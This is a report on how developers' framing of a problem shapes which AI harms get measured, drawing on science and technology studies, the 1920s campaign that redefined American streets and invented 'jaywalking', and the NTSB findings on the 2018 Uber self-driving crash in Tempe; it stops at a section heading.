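# How problem framing by developers shapes which AI harms become visible

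## What a problem frame is and how it reaches a test

Developers of AI systems usually present what they build as the answer to a problem. Carmakers present self-driving cars as the answer to road deaths, and software companies present office assistants as the answer to slow work. This framing helps sell the product, but it also guides what the developers measure. A team that sets out to prevent crashes will count crashes, but it may not count the bus passengers delayed by a stalled self-driving car. A harm is *visible* when routine records or tests register it, so that somebody can count it and act on it. Other harms tend to be known only through anecdotes.

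A *problem frame* is a shared account of what is wrong, who or what causes it, and what would count as fixing it. For example, one account of road deaths is that people die because drivers make mistakes, and the fix is a computer driver that makes fewer. This account has plenty of support. Tennant and Stilgoe (2021) note in *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* that people still blame more than 90% of car accidents on driver error. Another account is that people die because streets put fast, heavy vehicles next to people on foot, and the fix is slower traffic. People who hold these accounts may sincerely care about the same deaths, but the first group will ask how often the computer crashes compared with a human driver, while the second will ask how fast cars go past a school.

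### Publicity and bias

A problem frame is the account of a problem that people developing a product have in mind when they write the test plan, and it may or may not match the company's advertising. A Victorian advertisement for the "Facile" bicycle promised "almost absolute safety", but the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) point out in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* that engineers at the time knew the machine's height and the rider's forward position caused safety problems. Tennant and Stilgoe found a similar gap when they interviewed 50 developers, researchers and others with a stake in self-driving cars between 2019 and 2021. Companies publicly described vehicles that would go anywhere on their own, but in the interviews everyone admitted that such a car cannot simply teach itself to drive, and developers talked about its dependence on detailed maps and human safety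 drivers.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, distinguishes the "strategic frame" that a firm or industry adopts on purpose from the "technological frame" through which a group understands a technology. The two influence each other. One of the paper's examples of a strategic frame comes from the recycling industry, which fought for years against the phrase "resource recovery" because it grouped recycling with burning rubbish. Once the phrase became "resource recovery and recycling", the advantages of recycling were easier to see and the industry grew rapidly. The new wording seems to have changed what people compared.

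Bias, in the narrow sense, means that a model's errors differ between groups, as when a face-recognition system misidentifies women more often than men. To look for bias, an auditor has to count errors, which requires a definition of the right answer, and people choose that definition when they frame the problem. A model can therefore have the same error rate for every group and still predict the wrong thing for all of them. *ECHO* (2025), a method for anticipating AI harms, makes a related distinction between biases, which originate in choices about data, modelling, evaluation or deployment, and harms, which arise from several factors at once, some of them social.

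### Four ideas from science and technology studies

Science and technology studies examines how social groups shape knowledge and machines. Its researchers developed most of the concepts needed here by studying bicycles, chemicals and government policy.

Pinch and Bijker argued that different groups can understand one artefact so differently that it amounts to several, which is called *interpretive flexibility*. Their standard example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s. Young men rode it to impress women, while women knew it as a machine that caught their skirts and threw them. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a chapter in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*, uses the names "Macho machine" and "Unsafe machine" for these two views of the bicycle.

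Bijker later added the *technological frame*, his term for the way one social group understands a technology and its problems. According to Klein and Kleinman's (2002) summary in *The Social Construction of Technology*, such a frame can include a group's goals, key problems, rules of thumb and testing procedures. People who share a frame therefore tend to agree on what a fair test looks like, and they may never notice that they have agreed. Anthis and colleagues describe a 1994 case study by Orlikowski and Gash in which technologists judged a new tool by technical metrics alone, while its users thought about how it fitted their existing work.

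Disputes between such groups can end when people restate the problem a technology is meant to solve, which Pinch and Bijker call *closure by redefinition*. Dunlop and his allies offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration, but racing cyclists did not regard vibration as a problem, most engineers thought the tyre a monstrosity, and the public found it ugly. When it appeared on a racing bicycle, the crowd laughed until the bicycle outpaced every rival. Nobody had persuaded the racers to care about vibration, but they now saw the tyre as a way to go faster, which they already cared about. Klein and Kleinman give the programmer's version, "That's not a bug, it's a feature!", and the historian Peter Norton describes a similar case involving American streets in the 1920s.

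*Actor-Network Theory* (Callon, 1998) explains why no frame takes in everything. People can calculate only after they have drawn a boundary around what they will take into account. They need a list of possible outcomes, a ranking of those outcomes, and a list of actions that lead to each. Economists call whatever stays outside an externality, as when the owners of a chemical plant work out their costs without considering the fishermen and bathers downstream. Callon calls drawing the boundary *framing* and the leakage across it *overflowing*, and he argues that overflowing never stops. If the owners bring the fishermen into the calculation, other effects turn up outside the new boundary. Every test therefore leaves something out, so it is more useful to ask who is harmed by what stayed outside, and whether anyone goes back to look, than to object that a test is incomplete.

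In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), Jasanoff, a Harvard professor of science and technology studies, argues that policymakers should revisit how they defined a problem as well as how they solved it. "Institutions see only what their discourses and practices permit them to see," she writes. Regulators who test one chemical at a time, for example, cannot learn what happens to people exposed to many, as people normally are, and refining the single-chemical tests does not help. Disasters do not always prompt a rethink either. After the gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands, the chemical industry improved its internal accounting and risk communication but developed no new methods for assessing what happens when a company moves a plant design into a very different industrial culture.

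In *Introducing the 'What's the Problem Represented to be?' approach*, the policy scholar Carol Bacchi (2012) starts from a proposed solution and works backwards to the problem it implies. For example, a policy that offers women training to improve their chances of promotion represents their lack of training as the problem. Bacchi then asks what the proposal does not treat as a problem, such as the habits of the people who decide promotions, and whether one could think about the matter differently. She is interested in assumptions that policymakers have not examined, and expressly sets aside deliberate spin. Her later commentary, *Governing AI*, discusses a study by Pham and Davies that applies the method to the European Union's AI Act. They found that the policy documents represent AI as both necessary for productivity and a threat to citizens' rights, with the notion of risk linking the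 two. They also asked whose rights the documents overlook, and raised the case of people on the move.

### From a goal to a published figure

A frame reaches the public record through a series of ordinary decisions. People start with a goal. They choose a *target*, the thing the system will predict or optimise, and a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. They pick a *metric*, the formula for the score, and a *test*, the data and conditions under which they calculate it. Then they publish a report. The early steps, which turn a broad goal into something a system can predict or optimise, are called *problem formulation*. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas have observed data scientists doing this work for car loans.

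Here is an invented example. A landlord with 20,000 flats buys software to sort repair requests.

- Goal: tenants live in homes that are in good repair.
- Target: which reported faults will get worse within a month.
- Proxy: whether a repair crew had to come back for a second visit.
- Metric: the share of second visits that the software flagged in advance.
- Test: last year's repair log.
- Report: "The software catches nine in ten repeat repairs."

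Each step is reasonable, but together they turn a question about homes into one about repair crews' schedules, which leaves out any tenant who never rings the landlord. Nobody decided to leave that tenant out. The supplier believed that repairs go wrong because the office handles requests in the wrong order, so the repair log looked like a good place to check.

### Where a harm drops out

This process can miss a harm because nobody thinks of it, nobody measures it, or nobody publishes it. This report calls these harms *unimagined*, *unmeasured* and *unreported*. None of the writers above uses these categories. They are meant to sort the cases that follow, and some harms will fit them awkwardly.

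Suppose tenants learn that the software puts small faults last, so they stop reporting them. If the supplier never thinks of that possibility, the harm is unimagined. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposal for assessing AI risks, argues that internal audits and ready-made checklists fail to recognise new and unforeseen harms. Someone has to think of a harm before it can go on a checklist. Jasanoff describes a similar failure among regulators, who had not appreciated that they needed information on the long-term effects of many hazardous chemicals. No one discovered how little of it existed until people had been accidentally exposed to dioxin, PCBs and methyl isocyanate (the Bhopal gas).

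An unmeasured harm is one that people know about but have no figures for. The landlord's staff may know that some tenants never ring about repairs, perhaps because they fear a rent rise, but the repair log only records the calls that tenants make. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), an analysis of the measures that researchers use to check AI systems against ethical principles, found a significant gap between where people take measurements and where harms occur. It also found few measures of how the parts of a system affect one another.

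A harm goes unreported if, for example, the supplier breaks its nine in ten figure down by language, finds that it is seven in ten for tenants who speak little English, and leaves this out of the brochure. Jasanoff notes that governments often leave safety studies to producers, and that rules protecting trade secrets can make the results harder for outsiders to see.

Harms that nobody measured need a different remedy from harms that were measured but not disclosed. A disclosure law does nothing about a harm that nobody measured, and inviting more people to the design meeting does not get existing figures released.

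### Whether frames explain anything

Even if all of this is true, frames may not affect what companies measure. Companies measure what is profitable to measure, with the data they already have, under pressure from competitors and regulators. The landlord's supplier looks at repeat visits because they cost the landlord money, and the landlord is the customer. On this view, people use the frame to explain decisions they would have made anyway.

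Klein and Kleinman support this point with one of Bijker's own cases, the fluorescent lamp. Lamp manufacturers and electricity companies settled on a high-intensity lamp that guaranteed continued sales of electricity, although another design would have let consumers buy less. Bijker mentions in passing that nobody informed the public, but Klein and Kleinman think he overlooked the explanation. Two concentrated industries controlled access to the design process, scattered consumers had no organised way to take part in it, and the manufacturers could not promote lamps without the utilities' help. Those facts may explain the lamp better than how the industry's engineers thought.

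Prell (2009), in *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'*, came to a similar doubt through fieldwork. She followed Connected Kids, an online information system about youth services in Troy, New York, and interviewed 37 people involved. The project began because the city's Youth Bureau had closed and a city official wanted local organisations to coordinate better. The team then applied for a grant from 3Com, a networking equipment maker that was offering hardware to groups that could name a community need for it. It presented its system as that need and changed the name from Youth Online to emphasise networking. The National Science Foundation later awarded the project $900,000. Prell concluded that access to resources set the project's direction, and that the concept of a technological frame can hide this because it covers nearly everything.

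Interests also leave some behavior unexplained. Anthis and colleagues recall the Mann Gulch fire of 1949. The firefighters who died had kept their equipment and were still trying the techniques they had learned, while the foreman dropped his tools, lit a fire to clear a safe area, and lived. Fighting a wildfire is very different from working on a product team, but all the men had the same interest in staying alive, so incentives alone cannot explain why the foreman acted differently from his crew.

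Another difficulty is circular reasoning. Bacchi infers how a problem is represented from the proposed solution, which works well as criticism. But if a researcher infers a developer's frame from what the developer measured, the frame cannot also explain why the developer measured it. The evidence for the frame has to come from another source, preferably an earlier one, such as planning documents, interviews or minutes of design meetings. With that evidence, the rival explanations make different predictions.

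| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Problem frame | Early documents define the problem in a way that leaves the harm out, although data on it were cheap to get. Bodies with no money at stake missed it too if they shared the definition. Developers begin counting once somebody restates the problem. |
| Money and other interests | People inside the company knew. Counting the harm threatened sales or invited regulation. The company goes on resisting after outsiders point the harm out. |
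| Missing data | Developers tried to count the harm, or wrote that they wanted to, and could not. Counting starts when the data arrive, with no change in how anyone describes the problem. |
| Poor engineering | The developer's own test plan covered the harm, and the staff ran the test badly or skipped it. |

The best evidence that a frame, and not just the company's interests, kept a harm from being counted is that counting it would have been easy and would have benefited the company. When someone had the figure but withheld it, the company's interests are usually the better explanation. Many cases will involve both, because a company can adopt a frame for profit and keep believing in it after it stops being profitable. For such cases, Klein and Kleinman suggest stopping the process at a given moment and asking, at least tentatively, what is affecting what. That requires internal documents,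 which outsiders seldom get without an accident investigation, a lawsuit or a leak.

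## How American streets were redefined for cars, 1915 to 1930

In the 1920s, car dealers, manufacturers and motor clubs openly discussed, in trade journals and speeches, how they wanted the public to think about road deaths. The historian Peter Norton used these records to explain how American city streets became places for cars. In *What Are Streets For?*, the introduction to his book *Fighting Traffic*, Norton (2008) argues that engineers could not rebuild the streets for motorists until most people believed that motorists belonged there. He applies to the street the method that Pinch and Bijker used to study the bicycle.

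### Cars as intruders

In 1910 people in American cities crossed the road wherever they liked and let their children play in it. Norton notes in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* that in 1914 the Chamber of Commerce in Rome, New York, asked people not to "manicure your nails on the street car tracks". In the 99% Invisible podcast episode *The Modern Moloch*, he compares the street of that time to a city park, where people may do much as they please as long as they do not endanger others or make a nuisance of themselves. Cars driven at the speeds that made them worth buying were both a danger and a nuisance.

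In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was ten miles an hour, about as fast as anything in the street had moved before cars. When a car hit somebody, most people blamed the driver. New York's highest court said in 1913 that cars could be a serious danger because of their size and weight, and it held motorists to a high standard of care. In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down a city's rule that pedestrians must cross at right angles or on crosswalks. A safety expert remarked in 1923 that the average juror made the car owner pay regardless of who had caused the accident.

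Traffic deaths rose steeply. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) lists 36 deaths for 1900 and 751 for 1908. Norton (2007) estimates in *Street Rivals* that traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the decade before. About three-quarters of the dead in cities were pedestrians, and Norton said in a University of Virginia (2006) article that half of those pedestrians were children. Cities held parades for the dead children and built monuments to them. In 1923 a St Louis newspaper printed a cartoon of a driver kneeling before a car's grille and offering it a bowl of children's bodies, as worshippers had supposedly offered children to the god Moloch.

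Norton's article *Four Paradigms* (2015) argues that Americans of the 1920s wanted to respond to road deaths by slowing cars down or keeping them out. Some historians have concluded that people tolerated these deaths unusually well, but according to the article, those historians looked for the responses that later safety experts would have recommended and did not find them.

### Four ways to see a traffic accident

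Everyone agreed that traffic jams were bad and the deaths intolerable. Norton sorts the groups that argued about these problems by their technological frames, in Bijker's sense.

| Frame | Who mainly held it | What they asked | What they wanted done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Parents, pedestrians | Who is guilty? | Low speed limits, punishment of drivers |
| Order | Police | Who is disrupting the street? | Officers at corners, respect for custom |
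| Efficiency | Street railways, downtown businesses, traffic engineers | Who is wasting street space? | Less kerbside parking, fewer unnecessary car trips |
| Freedom | Car dealers, manufacturers and motor clubs | What is stopping people from driving? | More road, higher speeds, careful pedestrians |

Parents saw traffic in moral terms and assumed that children were innocent. This made the speed of cars hard to overlook, but it discouraged people from asking whether some pedestrians took foolish risks. The police were used to dealing with disorder, so at first they defended the old customs of the street. But overworked officers at busy corners complained about pedestrians who ignored their signals, and they were among the early users of the word "jaywalker".

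Engineers focused on street space. They spoke of "the parking evil" because parked cars took up room that moving traffic could have used. Harland Bartholomew, an engineer for the St Louis City Plan Commission, wrote in 1924 that no city could afford to provide for unlimited traffic of every kind, and that the first step was to cut unnecessary trips. This was a problem for car sellers because a private car uses far more street space per passenger than a streetcar. The car industry had often worked with the engineers, but after sales slumped in 1923 and 1924, it had reason to worry that cities were running out of room for its customers.

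By the mid-1920s the car interests had begun to call themselves "motordom" and had developed their own frame. They described low speed limits as oppression, and in 1924 an Ohio motor club complained of "hog-tying the automobile". They treated traffic as demand, which the authorities should meet by building roads, as a shop meets demand by ordering more stock. On this view motorists had paid for their roads, although Norton points out that the petrol tax was still a very minor source of street funding in the 1920s.

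The groups were less distinct than they appear in the table. Streetcar riders were also pedestrians, because they had to walk into the road to board, but streetcar companies sometimes wanted stricter control of people on foot.

### The Cincinnati vote

Police could hardly enforce the low speed limits, so some people wanted cars fitted with governors, devices that stop a car's engine from taking it above a set speed. When the magazine *American City* surveyed police chiefs, 318 favoured compulsory governors and 161 opposed them. The limits they suggested averaged about 35 miles an hour.

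Campaigners in Cincinnati got an ordinance onto the November 1923 ballot that would have required governors limiting cars to 25 miles an hour. Norton reports that 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the city, signed petitions for it. According to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati’s Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*, the supporters' whole budget of $1,392.66 came from one manufacturer, who had once hit a small boy with his car. Their opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors and bought full-page advertisements warning that the ordinance would build a wall around the city. They also made the sound point that a driver could still exceed the limit by coasting downhill in neutral. The ordinance lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012.

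The vote is hard to reconcile with the view that the public regarded cars as intruders. About 28,000 fewer people voted for the ordinance than had reportedly signed the petition for it, though Norton says on the podcast that he cannot swear all the signatures were real. Money must have mattered, since opponents outspent supporters five to one. But the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council also opposed the ordinance, and neither sold cars. Motordom had not yet begun its national effort to change how people thought about streets. City people could be furious at drivers and still not want their own cars, or their customers' cars, limited to 25 miles an hour.

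The car interests won the vote easily, but it still frightened them. Norton thinks it taught them, more than any other event, that they would have to fight for a place in the city.

### How the argument ended

By 1930 most people accepted, gladly or not, that streets were mainly for motor vehicles. Norton explains this with three closure mechanisms, or ways a dispute over a technology ends.

One mechanism was closure by redefinition of the problem, which Pinch and Bijker found in the history of the air tyre. In 1922 an editorial in *Engineering News-Record*, a road-building journal, had already called for "a radical revision of our conception of what a city street is for". After Cincinnati, the car interests began to pursue this in earnest. Until then the question had been how to protect people from cars, and speed was the obvious culprit. The car interests blamed recklessness instead. The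 *Cincinnati Enquirer*, which carried a great deal of advertising for car dealers, attributed accidents to "men, not machines". Under this framing, pedestrians as well as drivers could be reckless, and a careful driver could go fast without doing anything wrong. At least one judge angrily denied that a pedestrian could be reckless.

Another is *rhetorical closure*, in which promotional language persuades people that the new way has solved a problem when it hasn't. Norton's example is the phrase "motor age". John Hertz, who ran Chicago's Yellow Cab Company, told people that they lived in a motor age and needed a motor-age sense of responsibility. The phrase made walking in the road sound like a custom left over from the time of horses. General Motors later promoted the idea at the 1939 World's Fair with Futurama, its model of a city without accidents or congestion. Norton also traces the phrase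 "love affair", used of Americans and their cars, to a 1961 television programme hosted by Groucho Marx and made for DuPont, which then owned about a third of General Motors. He thinks it led even people who disliked cars to blame an irrational passion and forget how many Americans had once hated cars.

Norton adds his own mechanism, *closure by control of use and misuse*. Fitting an armrest to the middle of a park bench, for example, makes sleeping there a misuse of the bench. Between about 1910 and 1930, what counted as misuse of the street changed from driving fast to walking in it. Norton's main evidence is the campaign against "jaywalking".

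### The invention of jaywalking

A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so "jay walker" was a rude term. In 1909 chauffeurs defended their joy-riding by claiming that it would hurt nobody if there were less jay walking. In 1911 a Kansas City newspaper used "jay walkers" for people who dawdled on the pavement and got in other pedestrians' way. When New York's police commissioner applied the term in 1915 to anyone who crossed in the middle of a block, the *New York Times* called it "truly shocking".

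After new compensation laws made factory owners responsible for industrial accidents, the owners used safety posters to shift some of the blame back to workers. The posters featured Otto Nobetter, a fictional fool who maimed himself every week. City safety campaigns used similar ridicule against pedestrians. In Syracuse in 1913, a man dressed as Santa Claus denounced careless walkers through a megaphone. San Francisco campaigners pulled people into mock outdoor courts in 1920. In 1921, Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids, Michigan, handed out cards telling people that they were jaywalking. The cards acknowledged that cutting corners had been acceptable when traffic was horse-drawn. In a New York parade, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown while the crowd laughed.

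Many people objected to the campaign against jaywalking. In Kansas City, women hit policemen with their parasols, and a Michigan couple collected about 15 of the Boy Scouts' cards by crossing everywhere except at the crosswalks. Critics tried to turn the insult on motorists with the term "jay driver". The American Automobile Association (AAA), worried that the worst motorists would provoke harsher laws, offered $25 for a similar word and chose "flivverboob". Neither word caught on. Norton thinks "jay driver" failed because it lacked a backer as powerful as motordom and because it never quite fitted, since a fast car made its owner look too modern to be a bumpkin.

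Pedestrians in Los Angeles had ignored police rules and the signs that the Automobile Club of Southern California put up at its own expense. In 1922 local interests formed the Los Angeles Traffic Commission. Norton writes in Streetsblog USA's *Why Americans Don't Walk* (2025) that it sounded like a public body but was a private club of businessmen, most of them in the car trade. Its chairman, Paul Hoffman, sold Studebakers. He knew that nobody would regard a car salesman's traffic law as impartial, so in July 1924 he had the commission hire Miller McClintock, a former English teacher writing a Harvard thesis on city traffic. McClintock's ordinance took effect on 24 January 1925. It reserved the roadway mainly for vehicles and streetcars, and in business districts it confined pedestrians to crosswalks.

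E. B. Lefferts of the automobile club led the campaign to win people over. He persuaded the city to delay strict enforcement, and for a week every radio station in Los Angeles broadcast nightly talks on the new rules. The police arrested a few defiant walkers, but mostly they blew a whistle and let passers-by stare. Lefferts considered ridicule far more effective than any other method. It also kept cases out of court, where a judge might have upheld the pedestrian's older rights. The ordinance did give pedestrians one power over traffic, which was to stop cars by raising a hand at crossings without signals. The *Los Angeles Times* observed that nobody was hurt doing this because no pedestrian believed the cars would stop, and so nobody tried.

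In a Planetizen article (2024) on the centenary of McClintock's draft, Norton described how the ordinance spread. In 1927 and 1928, a committee chaired by a Cadillac salesman adapted it into a Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance, which the US Department of Commerce issued under its own name. By late 1930, 23 cities outside California had adopted all or part of it, and New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin had made versions of it state law.

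Children learned the new rules at school, where the AAA had become the leading provider of safety lessons by the late 1920s. The lessons relied on children to shame one another. In 1925, a student jury in Detroit convicted a twelve-year-old of jaywalking and sentenced the child to wash blackboards for a week, as 1,300 schoolchildren watched.

### Who counted the accidents

While safety campaigns were teaching people how to cross the road, car makers began compiling accident figures themselves. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce represented every large manufacturer except Ford. One of its leaders, George Graham, disliked that newspapers reported "automobile deaths" whether or not the driver was at fault. In 1924 the chamber launched a free accident news service. Reporters filled in forms supplied by the chamber, which decided who was to blame in each case and sent back statistics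 and suggestions for preventing accidents. Graham had already announced that the forms would show pedestrians were at fault most of the time.

Bruce Cobb, a magistrate in New York's traffic court, observed in November 1924 that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents. He suspected that the auto industry was behind this, and remarked that such figures depended on the viewpoint of the statistician. Norton searched five large newspapers for "jaywalking" and its variants, and found 119 articles in all the years up to 1922 and 124 in 1924 alone. The timing fits Cobb's suspicion but does not prove it, because city safety campaigns were spreading the word at the same time. Norton suspects that advertising shaped what the *Cincinnati Enquirer* and the *Los Angeles Times* wrote about cars, but says he cannot prove it.

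A single collision can be recorded as a person crossing in the wrong place or as a car moving too fast to stop. Both descriptions may be accurate, but they point to different remedies. After 1930, Norton writes, Americans sought safety through pedestrian control, school lessons, penalties for reckless drivers and "foolproof highways". *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*, a University of North Carolina summary of his work, dates this "control" approach from the 1920s to the 1960s. Cincinnati recorded 103 deaths in the year of the vote, 157 in 1929 and 201 in 1934.

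People also got used to road deaths. Streetsblog SF's *How America's Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter of Fact* (2015) describes Itai Vardi's research on how the early "moral panic" over them gave way to today's matter-of-fact tone. The choice of denominator for death rates probably helped. *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, from the National Safety Council, which ran many of the 1920s campaigns, shows deaths rising from 4,200 in 1913 to 44,762 in 2023, yet describes safety as vastly improved "by all measures". Deaths per 10,000 vehicles did fall, from about 32 to fewer than 2. But the population grew only about three and a half times over those years, so an American is now roughly three times as likely to die in a crash in a given year as in 1913. Rates per vehicle or per mile measure how dangerous driving is, but not whether people have to drive more than they used to.

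Accident forms did not record other losses, such as a person giving up walking to the shops or a child no longer playing outside. Norton argues that officials later relied on the new ordinances to raise speed limits and to treat pedestrians as a cause of delay. Eventually officials removed marked crosswalks, on the theory that these gave pedestrians a false sense of security. Many streetcar companies failed, partly because cars were in their way, and people who could barely afford a car had to buy one. These harms were unmeasured, in this report's terms, but many people at the time had predicted them, including the Philadelphia judge who warned that children would soon have no rights in the streets.

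### How much the frame explains

Norton probably makes the streets of 1900 sound too settled. He calls ideas about the street "stable in 1900", although in *Street Rivals* he also says the balance between its users was always delicate. Cars made an existing conflict over the street much worse. Cities had begun to treat streets as traffic arteries in the late nineteenth century, when they let streetcar companies lay tracks along them, and electric streetcars also killed people.

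Motordom did not invent the control of pedestrians either. Norton himself told Hill (2025), in *Walk*, that Minneapolis and Boston had pedestrian rules by 1910, and Bunk's *Peter Norton*, a page of excerpts on American history, dates the first arrests of jaywalkers to Kansas City in 1912. Cincinnati Magazine's *Cincinnati Surrendered To The Automobile When Jaywalking Was Outlawed* explains that the city's 1917 ordinance limited cars to 8 miles an hour downtown and confined pedestrians to pavements and crosswalks. The city evidently saw the rules as a bargain between drivers and pedestrians. Norton replies that cities barely enforced the early rules, and he credits Los Angeles with finding a way to make people obey them.

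The harder objection is that the car interests had plain commercial motives, which they sometimes admitted. Hoffman told an audience in 1956 that he claimed "no altruism whatsoever", because he had been in the car business. Motordom paid for the experts and the advertisements, and put its own people on the committee that drafted the model law. It also had friends in office, including Washington's first traffic director, an AAA executive who wanted police to force jaywalkers back to the kerb in front of passing motorists. According to a review in the journal *Isis*, reprinted by the blog Automobile and American Life (2009), *Fighting Traffic* shows that interest groups decided how Americans would use the car. On that reading, people adopted the freedom frame because it suited them.

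Commercial interests seem to explain the change in the 1920s. Graham's speeches in particular look like strategy, since he reached his conclusion before he had the data. Those interests explain much less about the decades afterwards. Teachers who drilled children at the kerb had nothing to sell, and Norton says that after 1930 even most jaywalkers would have agreed that they were jaywalking.

Historians also disagree about how much persuasion Americans needed. Scott Bottles studied Los Angeles and concluded that the public chose the car over mass transport. Norton answers that Los Angeles was the least representative big city in the country, with mild weather, a small downtown and more car owners than anywhere else. He has a point, but voters in Cincinnati, which had none of those advantages, still sided with motorists. Records that might settle some of this are hard to get. The AAA gave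 Norton free access to its library in 1994, but when he returned in 2005, staff turned him away and questioned whether the library existed.

Motordom is therefore an imperfect model for AI developers. AI companies also lobby governments, but a product team choosing a test is rarely trying to win a public argument, as the car makers were. Gaps in an AI company's figures are not necessarily the work of somebody like Graham. The harms differ too, because newspapers constantly reported road deaths and the dispute was over who was at fault, whereas many harms from AI systems have no such record. The comparison is more useful on two narrower points. An industry can influence what the public knows by offering to do the counting, as the car makers did with their free forms. A frame built for profit can also seem like common sense to a later generation. An engineer who has used crosswalks since childhood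 may, without any commercial motive, think of somebody crossing mid-block as an exception.

### Jaywalking laws today

Several American states and cities have recently relaxed the jaywalking rules they inherited from the 1920s. Schmitt, in *The Progress of Jaywalking Reform*, lists Virginia as the first state to decriminalise jaywalking, in March 2021, followed within months by Kansas City and Nevada. California's Freedom to Walk Act took effect in January 2023, and Denver made jaywalking the lowest priority for its police. By then more than 52 million people lived in places that had relaxed the law, according to America Walks' *The Movement to Decriminalize Walking Notching More Wins*. New York City repealed its ban in 2025, according to New York City Council's *Decriminalizing Everyday Behavior*. The old rules survive elsewhere, though some carry only a token penalty. GBH's *New York legalized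 jaywalking. Could Massachusetts be next?* (2024) reported that the fine in Massachusetts could be one dollar.

The reformers' main concern was policing. In Denver, Black people made up 10 per cent of the population but received 41 per cent of the jaywalking tickets. In Los Angeles the figures were about 9 and 32 per cent. Widera (2024), in *Pedestrian Mobilities at the Crossroads*, argues that California changed how officers behave but did not change the priority given to cars. Crosswalks on West Adams Boulevard in Los Angeles are still a quarter of a mile apart, and police may still fine people for crossing when a reasonably careful person would not. Similarly, a spokesperson for New York's mayor told ABC News' *Crossing against the light?* that pedestrians may still be liable in civil suits for accidents that jaywalking causes.

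Opponents of repeal also have evidence. *It's Now Legal to Jaywalk in New York City* (Planetizen, 2024) reports that 200 people died in New York over five years while crossing mid-block or against the signal, about 34 per cent of all pedestrian deaths. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2021, he wrote that pedestrians were partly to blame in at least 63 per cent of the state's pedestrian deaths. Cities should not ignore how people cross, but the New York figure includes only the victim's position and not the car's speed. Shares of blame also depend on who assigns them, as Cobb observed in 1924.

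The Netherlands responded differently to a similar outcry. When rising traffic killed many children in the 1970s, a group called Stop de Kindermoord ("stop the child murder") held bicycle demonstrations and closed roads so that children could play. The country now has more than 35,000 kilometres of separate cycle lanes. California's less ambitious law passed partly because officials did not expect it to change the number of deaths much, and legislators agreed to review it after five years.

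## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car owned by the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at a point without a crosswalk. This was the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber and reconstructed the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the software in unusual detail, so readers can see which assumptions about people in the road the engineers built into it.

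### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving system. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat and was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was doing about 44 miles an hour on a dry, lit road. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. After that, the software tracked her mostly with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

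| Seconds before impact | What the software labelled her | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere, by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
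| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency for the first time. It then held off braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay, which they called *action suppression*, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software was supposed to check the hazard during the delay while the operator took over, but it didn't alert her when the delay began.

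When the one-second delay ended, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The engineers had capped automatic braking at about 0.7 g, although police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. They had also ruled out hard braking that would reduce the severity of a collision but not prevent it. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. The car had slowed slightly by then, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

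### Why the label mattered

The software predicted an object's path from the usual goal of that type of object and the places where the sensors had already detected it. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary, so it ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking across the road, but after each new label the software treated her as an object that had just appeared. Even when a label lasted long enough for the software to build up some history, it assumed she was heading up the road with the traffic.

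The label "pedestrian" would have helped only partly, because the software gave pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict that somebody would cross mid-block if it kept recognising that person as a pedestrian and could measure the direction of travel. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the technical papers behind the final report, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", a phrase that newspapers repeated.

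That phrase can make the missing category sound like the whole cause. Both NTSB documents attribute the software's failure to label Herzberg a pedestrian to her crossing away from a crosswalk. But the final report's analysis lists three separate failures. The software could not identify her, it discarded her earlier positions, and it had no jaywalking goal to assign. The technical description fits the analysis better, because in it the software chooses labels from sensor data and assigns goals afterwards. If so, a jaywalking goal alone would not have saved her, because the software would have assigned it only to someone it had already recognised as a pedestrian. Keeping her earlier positions would probably have done more.

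### From a traffic rule to a forecast

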